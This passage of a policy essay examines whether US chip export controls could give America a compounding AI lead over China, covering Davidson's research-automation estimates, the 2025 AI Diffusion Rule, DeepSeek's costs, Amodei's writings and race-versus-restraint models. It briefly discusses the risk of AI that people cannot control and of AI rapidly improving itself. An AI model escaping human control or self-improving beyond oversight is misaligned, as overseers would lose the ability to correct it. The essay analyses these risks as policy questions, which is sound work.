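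Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible. He argues that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an automated laboratory might change it by a factor of thousands. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects AI researchers to waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones, gains that have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI predicting some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

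His best argument is historical. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments anyone could run near the size of the largest models fell sharply. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is strong evidence that progress doesn't depend on full-scale experiments. But laboratories also hired many more researchers and ran many more small experiments during that time. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could add researchers, but it couldn't increase the number of small experiments in the same way.

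Davidson ended up unsure, estimating a 10 to 40% chance that software efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. The disagreement has not narrowed much since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In Davidson's formula, an elasticity of 0.61 limits progress to about three times today's pace, 0.83 limits it to about thirty times, and zero allows no speed-up. The central value draws on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy, the kind of evidence Davidson distrusts.

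### Why the two halves of the argument pull apart

The compounding-lead argument works only if AI research is easy to automate and also requires many chips, but each of these conditions makes the other less likely.

If AI researchers can largely replace experiments, the loop runs fast on a fixed stock of hardware, and that speed makes the lead very valuable. But a rival with fewer chips can run it too. China would have 3 million AI researchers instead of 20 million, and at λ = 0.5 it would need 2.45 times as long to reach any given point. If the United States took a year and a half to get there, China would arrive in under four years without outside help, and sooner with it. Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI. Eth and Davidson, who think a software explosion quite likely, write that in such a world "hardware constraints are irrelevant for AI becoming incredibly powerful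 very quickly". They were worried about safety rules that rely on counting compute, but the same problem applies to export controls.

If experiments do need chips, export controls have a large effect. Suppose, using Ho and Whitfill's compute share, that experiments make up two thirds of research effort and thinking the rest. Doubling a country's chips then speeds up its research by as much as before, but better software adds only a third as much as it did. With λ and β both at 0.5, the American lead levels off at about 15 times, before any spillovers, instead of widening forever. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, with an elasticity well below 1, the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to compute. Six times the chips then allow six times the research effort, permanently, but AI that builds AI adds nothing to that ratio. The case for controls would then be the ordinary one,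 that more compute makes better models, and it would hold even if nobody ever automated research.

Even if experiments must be run at full scale, a chip shortage might hurt China less than it seems. In Whitfill and Wu's version, the number of experiments a laboratory can run at the size of its own largest model is what matters. A Chinese laboratory with a sixth of the chips that trains models a sixth as large can run as many of these experiments as an American one. The shortage hurts when the Chinese laboratory tries to match the American model's size.

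The argument is strongest if AI labour can replace enough experiments to keep the loop going, if extra researchers speed up progress a lot (a high λ), and if secrets leak slowly compared with the pace of research. None of these conditions is absurd, but nobody has shown that all three hold together. The loop may also not have to run for ever, if the United States could use a temporary lead to secure a permanent advantage.

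In September 2026 the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the gain since coding agents arrived was roughly 9% per point and rising, drawing on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since AI could become very good at optimising AI training while improving slowly at everything else. A country could then build a large lead in software efficiency and get little military or economic use from it.

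The estimates are poor partly because only a handful of companies have the evidence. Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to run proper experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues would settle for knowing how the companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. The companies have not published this breakdown, which would show how far AI labour already replaces chips.

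## January 2025: the worldwide chip rule, DeepSeek R1 and Amodei's unipolar world

Governments and investors have had to judge the value of chips without that information, and in January 2025 they reached very different conclusions within two weeks. On 13 January the Biden administration, with a week left in office, announced worldwide licensing rules for AI chips. On 20 January the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day because investors feared that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

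Dario Amodei made the case for controls before these events and again after them. On 6 January the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), which he wrote with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields of science by 2027. They thought whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because "AI gains will likely compound on one another". They did not explain how, and the phrase could mean that AI improves AI, or only that scientific and economic gains build on each other, as they always have.

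The four years were meant to fall within a longer delay in Chinese chipmaking. Amodei and Pottinger quoted the head of ASML as saying that equipment restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chips. They wanted the United States to track exported AI hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. Data centres in countries China might use to get around the controls could buy chips only if they met security standards and promised not to help Chinese AI. The rule issued a week later did much of this.

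### The AI Diffusion Rule

Officials feared that Chinese organisations were renting chips in foreign data centres, or setting up shell companies in countries that could still import them. Since 2023 the United States had required licences for chips bound for several such countries, but each large deal took months. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) gives the example of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It had to give up its investments in Chinese firms, strip out its Huawei equipment and partner with Microsoft before it could have Nvidia chips. Washington wanted a standard procedure to replace such negotiations, and divided the world into three tiers:

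| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement with Washington |
| Three | China and other adversaries | Almost none, as before |

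BIS measured the national caps in total processing performance (TPP), according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so a country that bought more powerful chips could have fewer of them. Fifty thousand H100s come to about 790 million TPP. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the caps.

Companies could exceed the caps if they accepted security requirements. A cloud company such as Microsoft could build in most countries without applying each time if it kept at least half its compute in the United States, no more than a quarter outside tier one and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country. A company based in tier two could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

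The rule also covered model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a note by a trade law firm, puts the starting threshold at 10^26 training operations. A tier-two country's basic allowance of 50,000 chips could do that many in about 23 days at the H100's peak speed, though real training runs are slower. No existing model had reached the threshold when BIS set it.

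Models with openly published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open ones, since controlling them would achieve little when anyone could download a stronger model. A Chinese developer could therefore cause the controls on comparable American models to lapse by publishing a strong enough model. DeepSeek published R1's weights a week after the announcement.

The government gave mostly the same reasons as in 2022 and 2023. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, names weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and mass surveillance as the dangers, and adds the economic aim that the world's AI should run "on American rails". BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule itself, opens with a similar list, drawn from the intelligence agencies,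 and adds military and intelligence uses. Neither list includes AI that speeds up AI research. When BIS announced the rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", a goal that makes sense whether or not a lead compounds.

The requirement that companies keep half their compute at home fits the compounding-lead argument, but fear of diversion to China explains it just as well. The strictest chip rule the United States had written therefore isn't evidence that officials had accepted the argument.

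Nvidia and Oracle, a large cloud company, lobbied hard against the rule. They argued that buyers in tier two would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Officials replied that China could not meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export them. Amodei and Pottinger had also pointed out that there was no notable cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. This was a good answer in January 2025, but it would weaken as Chinese production grew.

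The rule never took full effect, so nobody found out which side was right. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May. BIS promised a replacement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the Commerce Department later ruled out reviving the old rule, calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

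### What DeepSeek spent, and on which chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm that trades by algorithm and already had engineers and computing infrastructure. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes to reason at length before it replies. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1-preview.

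The cost that shocked investors, between $5 million and $6 million, was for V3, not R1. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, explained the calculation in *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), his testimony to a House committee that April. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 hours of processing on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Allen stressed that this covered only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It left out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model for users. Bank of America also called the figure "misleading" because it excluded research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

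The omitted experiments matter most for the compounding-lead argument. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, estimated from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If that is right, the H800s alone could have done V3's final run in less than 12 days, and the famous figure was the rental price of a small part of the computing DeepSeek could do in a year.

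DeepSeek never confirmed these holdings. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so confirming that it owned 10,000 of them would have meant DeepSeek admitting to a breach of American law. But there is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s as it claimed. The analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of its improvements suited chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. Allen accepted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s alone, but not that it owned only H800s.

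Commentators concluded from R1 that the controls had failed to hold China back and that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. The second conclusion, if true, would undermine the whole policy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how R1 energised people who already thought rapid efficiency gains had made chip controls obsolete. But evidence for one conclusion weakens the other, because the more advanced chips DeepSeek had, the more had got past the controls, and the less its success shows that developers can manage without large numbers of them.

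Allen thought the first claim had some merit and the second had none. He blamed the failure on the loophole in the 2022 rule that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. Officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that met the limits, leaving Chinese buyers with the V100 from 2017. But Nvidia builds its chips with spare parts that it can switch off if they are faulty, and it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that its policy wouldn't work as intended, yet it closed the loophole only in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the twelve months to that date.

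DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence about what a tight control would do, because the company bought many of its chips while the control was loose. Its progress also does not support the idea that a leader can rely on secrecy. Allen found that some of DeepSeek's improvements were new, while American companies already understood others but had not published them. If DeepSeek worked out the unpublished ones independently, better security in American laboratories would not have stopped it.

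DeepSeek published its methods, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply them to hundreds of thousands of chips and train even stronger models. On this view, spillovers also run from the follower to the leader, and developers with more compute benefit more from them. This argument holds only if developers can keep turning extra compute into better models, which the investors selling Nvidia's shares had begun to doubt.

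### Amodei's three dynamics

On 29 January, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He first used three patterns in AI development to explain why cheaper models do not reduce demand for chips.

The first is that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

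Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. An improvement that halves the cost lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the total saving was about fourfold a year. Companies do not pocket these savings. They spend the same money or more on a smarter model, because it is worth so much to them. (Nvidia's investors seem to have come round to this, since its share price had mostly recovered by March.)

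Finally, the kind of training that developers scale up sometimes changes. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong pretrained model could therefore catch up cheaply. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass once spending reached hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 was much less interesting. But he did not discuss R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason without first showing it worked examples, which some researchers thought was more significant than R1.

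Amodei then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, while DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money. Allen put the gap at roughly half a year, partly because he compared release dates, which were June 2024 for Sonnet and December for V3.

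By Amodei's estimates, V3's training cost was roughly on trend. If training costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet. Amodei judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in training cost, so it should have cost an eighth as much. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits Anthropic's few tens of millions for Sonnet. But this depends on his guess of fourfold. At the 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year, V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet had cost about $19 million. Sonnet probably cost more than that, though only Anthropic knows the exact figure, so V3 would look somewhat better than the trend.

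Amodei also guessed that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American developers. That difference alone could explain the delay, without any compounding. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with half the chips lags by 6 months, and one with a third lags by about 9.5. The growth rate is only illustrative, and one company is a small sample.

### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

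Amodei based his case for controls on the AI he expected in 2026 or 2027, which would be smarter than almost all people at almost everything. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought well-enforced controls were the only thing that could stop China from getting them too.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips of the H100's generation did not show that the controls had failed, because they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He put the cost of DeepSeek's chips at about $1 billion, an amount smugglers can hide. A million chips at the same price would cost $20 billion, and he doubted that anyone could hide even $10 billion. He also wanted to ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China.

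Amodei wrote that if China gets millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with "countries of geniuses in a datacenter" on both sides. He did not expect the balance to hold, because even with equal AI, China could devote more talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base could give it a commanding lead. If China does not get the chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies will have AI this powerful, and the world will be unipolar, at least for a while.

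AI building AI enters the argument only at this point, and Amodei was cautious about it. He wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last", but that there was "at least the possibility" that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Three weeks earlier, he and Pottinger had written that gains would likely compound.

Part of his conclusion holds without this possibility. He fears a bipolar world because of China's factories and its government's priorities, and a government that shares his fear has reason to delay that world even if it can't prevent it. But his forecast that the United States might take a "long-lasting" lead does depend on the possibility, because the advantage would have to outlast the shortage of chips.

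Amodei's own figures suggest that the chip shortage would delay China by roughly two or three years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a model that takes a million chips in 2026 takes about 60,000 two years later, roughly what DeepSeek reportedly had already. If it takes three million chips at first, the delay is about three years. China would get less than the full saving, since part of it comes from better chips that the controls would withhold, and it would have far fewer chips to run copies of the finished model. Still, something has to happen during those two or three years to make the US lead permanent, and the essay has one sentence about what that might be.

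### Doubts about the unipolar world

The unipolar world also requires that nobody steals the models. A Chinese intelligence service that copied the weights of the first such system would not need the millions of chips that trained it, and the security of American laboratories in 2025 gave little reason to think they could prevent this. Aschenbrenner had made that danger central, but Amodei's essay does not mention it. With few chips, however, China could run only a few copies of the stolen model, too few to make up Amodei's "country of geniuses". Controls would then preserve an American advantage in quantity, but both sides would have the same model, which is not the world Amodei described.

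A Chinese AI engineer agreed with much of Amodei's account of DeepSeek but rejected his conclusion. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, the engineer wrote that R1 was the expected next step rather than a miracle, and that DeepSeek had reached it first through very good engineering. He considered the belief that export controls could decide the race outdated. This is a fair objection if Amodei is right that costs fall on a predictable curve, because a follower can take the same curve to last year's best models, but it is weaker against someone who cares only about who has this year's best models.

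404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* pointed out that American companies were building military AI too, and that OpenAI had a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. This doesn't refute Amodei, who had claimed only that China could do more of it. But the article also asked why the only futures on offer were domination by American AI and domination by Chinese AI, when countries might instead agree not to turn the technology into weapons. Aschenbrenner had at least explained why he thought an early treaty would fail. Amodei did not consider a treaty, though he added in a footnote that China should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, and that the aim was to deny it military dominance.

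## What the lead is meant to achieve: bargaining, a democratic coalition or unipolar power

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei asked for a lead of some years but said little about what the United States should do with it. Advocates of controls want a lead for different reasons. Some want time to make AI safe, or a strong position from which to negotiate with China. Others want a coalition of democracies to set the terms on which the rest of the world gets powerful AI, or expect the lead to bring military and economic superiority that no rival could reverse. A one-year lead might be plenty for safety work but no help in gaining permanent superiority.

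### Time to be careful

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that he supported controls partly because he feared a race. If the two countries were level at every stage, neither would have a reason to stop, and opponents of any American safety law could object, rightly in his view, that China would jump ahead. But with a two-year lead, the United States could spend perhaps six months making its own systems safe and still be in front.

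A country can gain such a margin by going faster, but that uses up the time it wanted for caution. Export controls lengthen the margin without using up that time, so Amodei relied on them as far as he could. He didn't think mutual trust could replace them. A law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, so each can be careful without fearing that the others won't be, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. The margin didn't have to be permanent. He thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, long after a critical period that he expected by 2030 at the latest.

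Critics answer that the United States would lose its lead by using it to slow down. The two-country model gives an idea of how quickly the lead would shrink. With six times China's chips and a spillover rate of 1, the United States settles 1.45 doublings of software efficiency ahead, and China lags by seven months. If American developers then stop research for six months but keep their data centres, Chinese research and leaked ideas cut the gap to about 0.49 doublings. The pause would have to last nearly eleven months for China to draw level, longer than the lag itself, because China covers the same ground more slowly. After the six-month pause, the American lead grows back because the United States still has more chips, but recovering half of the lost ground takes eight months.

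If ideas leaked twice as fast, China would catch up in less than five and a half months, before the pause ended. A country that had got ahead through a discovery alone, with no more chips than its rival, would not regain its lead. An advantage in chips therefore buys time better than an equal advantage in secrets, though it still requires some secrecy.

Most of the safety measures that American legislators have debated would shorten the lead far less than a pause would. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety laws would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, while America had ten times China's compute. On his figures, the laws would reduce America's effective compute advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times. If compute grows fourfold a year, that shortens the lead by about five days. Alexander favours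 such laws and his estimate is rough, but an added cost ten times as high would still take less than two months off the lead.

Either kind of caution protects only against accidents in American laboratories. China would reach the same stage later, and an American lead would not make it more careful when it got there. Amodei hoped safety methods would spread and said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy them.

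He had lower hopes of an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China and that treaties might make things 10% safer. What could change this, he said, was convincing proof that AI endangered every country, and he told people who wanted a pause that their main task was to produce it. So for Amodei the evidence would bring China to terms, and the lead would cover the time until it arrived. Aschenbrenner had expected the lead itself to bring China to terms. (By September 2026, Amodei was listing global cooperation among the steps needed to pace AI development.)

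### The entente and its offer

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the other benefits with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same terms than facing a stronger enemy.

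Building a coalition by sharing AI's benefits takes a longer lead than a safety pause does, because the benefits arrive slowly. Amodei guessed that about half of AI's health gains might reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In his "dream scenario" for their economies, growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in a similar time. A country that joined in the first year would therefore be relying on a promise of later benefits. That promise is worth less if China is close behind, since China could offer its own models on easier terms and the coalition's only advantage would be AI about a year more advanced.

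Compounding would help by widening that difference, but Amodei did not rely on it in 2024. He based the entente mainly on chips and scale. In a footnote he assumed that developers would probably use powerful AI to build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit progress. He gave compounding a larger role in his writing the following January.

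The hardest step to believe is that the adversaries would give in. Amodei also wanted democracies to win the "information war" against autocracies. He imagined everyone carrying an AI as good at undermining a dictator as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's leaders could therefore lose power at home as well as abroad if they accepted the bargain. Aschenbrenner's version at least offered them something they would want, since the United States would stay out of China's internal affairs. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, quotes Amodei's bargain in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* and predicts a "rude awakening" for anyone who expects a superpower to accept it.

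Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, called the entente a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, he argued, but everyone loses if anyone builds an AI that people can't control. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wanted countries to press ahead with "tool AI", AI that its users can control, under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Each country would adopt the standards out of self-interest and could harmonise them with others later.

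Amodei also takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely it is. Tegmark was also nearly certain that an American race would provoke a Chinese one. Two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who also oppose racing, judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

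### Superiority that no rival can reverse

Donald Trump's second administration has made military dominance through AI an official concern. Its security strategy predicts that AI "will decide the future of military power", as quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for restraint instead. Researchers use a stricter term, decisive strategic advantage, for the extreme outcome. Under the definition adopted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), this means the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

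In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, distinguish two degrees of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue others without touching their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrents as well. To do that, the leading country would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or stop the missiles that survived.

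Nuclear weapons make a monopoly very hard to achieve, because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. If a country still had 300 warheads after an attack, a defence that stopped 99% of them would let three through. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the United States would not risk one major city even in a war with China that it expected to win. The leader would therefore need nearly perfect weapons, in large numbers, before its rival could respond. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that this is possible. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such weapons and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

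Katzke and Futerman add that the gain in military strength would have to be sudden. If it were gradual, other countries would keep up with projects of their own, or see where the leader was heading and intervene. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes believers in a decisive lead as expecting a "phase change", after which the leader could hold or even extend its lead indefinitely. A lead of months might be decisive if the leader passed that point before its rivals, but nobody knows where the point lies or whether it exists.

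A country could gain economic superiority without disarming anyone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it and nobody agrees to slow down. Forethought has also studied whether such rapid progress could let one country outgrow the rest.

An economy that fitted a century of 3% growth into ten years would grow by about 34% a year. If one country reached this rate two years before everyone else, its output relative to theirs would rise by a factor of 1.7, then stay at that ratio once they reached the same rate. A country that began with a quarter of world output would need a head start of about four years to produce half of it, and nearly thirteen years to produce ten times as much as everyone else combined.

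A short lead can do much more if growth keeps accelerating. If every economy eventually doubled in size every three months, one with a two-year head start would be 256 times as large as an otherwise identical economy. The compounding-lead argument faces more obstacles for a whole economy than for software, because factories, mines and power stations would have to double too. The leader would also have to put its AI to work. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, with no single finish line. Alexander thinks China has a similar plan to accept models one or two years behind and use them sooner in robots, drones and factories.

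### Why a rival might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues expect other countries to stop a bid for monopoly before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with espionage, then use hackers or bribed insiders to secretly spoil training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or ultimately fire missiles at it. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. So Hendrycks and colleagues want neither superpower to seek a monopoly, and want chip controls mainly to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states.

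If MAIM works as they describe, the compounding-lead argument undermines itself, because it gives China a reason to sabotage the lead.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by accepting the premises of the case for racing. If China can steal American research, it can keep pace, and if it can't, it may attack. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. First, China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have less reason to. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the project would need so many chips and so much electricity. Third, China might believe it could still win, but that requires a close race, which would leave no time for caution. This last case directly challenges Amodei's argument, because the margin he wanted for safety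 would itself alarm China.

Triolo worries most about Taiwan. He argues that Beijing might move against the island, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips TSMC makes there. Export controls mean China would lose less by stopping TSMC's factories, because it already can't buy their best chips. But an attack would cut off only future chips, and American data centres would keep running on those they had, so China would have to act early, before it could know whether the American lead would be decisive.

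Several things make a preventive attack less likely than this suggests. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but never did, although it was much stronger than China and feared the result. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about the danger, and that China would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to destroy China's independence, all of which are uncertain. China might also expect to catch up later. Alexander thinks that, with a few exceptions such as the head of DeepSeek, people in China don't really believe in superintelligence. If he is right, Beijing has little reason to attack, but also little reason to bargain over superintelligence.

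Sabotage is also a poor way to keep the peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Countries can count each other's missiles and aircraft, but their estimates of each other's AI are often wrong, so a government could attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence or overlook one that was close. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather make the United States resilient enough to withstand sudden advances by others, however the race goes.

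### Power inside the leading country

An AI that could overpower other countries' armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes a successful coup much more likely, and that a race increases the danger because developers would work fast and in secret. Even if the United States won, democracy would depend on the goodwill of one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs objected to the entente partly because it would strengthen an American government that the magazine accused of invading one country and trying to starve another.

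Amodei acknowledged in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the struggle between democracy and autocracy would continue within each country, and that his plan needed "extraordinarily wise decisions". A better reply is that chip controls limit China's compute but don't determine how Americans divide their own. If several companies have equally good AI and must all follow the same law, none can easily dominate the country.

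But competition among those companies makes it harder to use the lead to proceed cautiously, because each fears losing ground to the others. A single national project like the one Aschenbrenner expected could slow down whenever its leaders chose, but it would put all the power in one place. Amodei proposed having several companies follow one set of safety rules, but the United States had no such rules at the time.

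### Whether a lead can buy an agreement

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a game. If both countries hold back, each scores 10, and if both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, each country prefers to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is better than one in nine. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

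The result depends on giving a lone winner only 2 points. Katzke and Futerman think racing would probably lead to war, uncontrolled AI or the end of democracy at home. Someone who expects an "eternal 1991" might give the winner more than 10, in which case each country does best to race, whatever the other does. A RAND study found that the contest for AGI could turn out that way, but both governments might also decide racing was too dangerous. A big lead makes agreement harder, because the leader has more to gain by going on alone and the follower has more reason to doubt the leader's promises.

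Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. American restraint today is weak evidence of what the United States would do once no other country could punish it, and its intentions could change with new leaders or the temptation of so much power. Public pledges would therefore help only a little. Patell and Guest would prefer measures that made it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, but the strongest of these need technology that doesn't exist yet. They are more hopeful if China is worried about American intentions but not certain of the worst, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

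This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's sequence, in which the United States establishes clear superiority and then offers generous terms, because by then it would have no need to keep its word. The entente has the same weakness and also threatens the Chinese government's hold on power. Both would work better if the offer came while China could still do serious harm, and if membership depended on safety rather than politics. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses a proposal of this kind, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which would use a share of AI's benefits to draw countries into a coalition on safe development.

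Chips also make a better bargaining tool than superior software. The United States could sell them in stages in return for inspections and stop if China broke the agreement, but it could not take back an algorithm once shared. Each sale would reduce the compute ratio, so this strategy only makes sense for advocates who would give up part of the lead, not for those who think it must be permanent.

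Using the lead only to gain time avoids both contradictions. It doesn't require China's agreement, and the US can use its chips to rebuild the part of its lead that it loses during a pause. Anthropic's 2026 target of a 12- to 24-month lead is about the right size for this, provided that American companies slow down together and their methods don't leak too quickly. This use of the lead also depends least on compounding, because a steady lead would be enough.

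Advocates of permanent superiority can avoid this problem only by giving up on a bargain with China. They would need the lead to grow so fast that China had no time to respond. That requires the strongest form of compounding, and it is also the case in which people would be most likely to lose control of the AI.

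## April 2025 to July 2026: Washington permits some chip sales to China

A US lead shrinks if China can buy the chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit the 2023 thresholds. Eight months later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. By July 2026 few H200s had arrived, partly because Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy them.

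### The H20 and the trade truce

On 14 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China "for the indefinite future". Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had argued that further controls could erode American competitiveness, NBC Miami reported.

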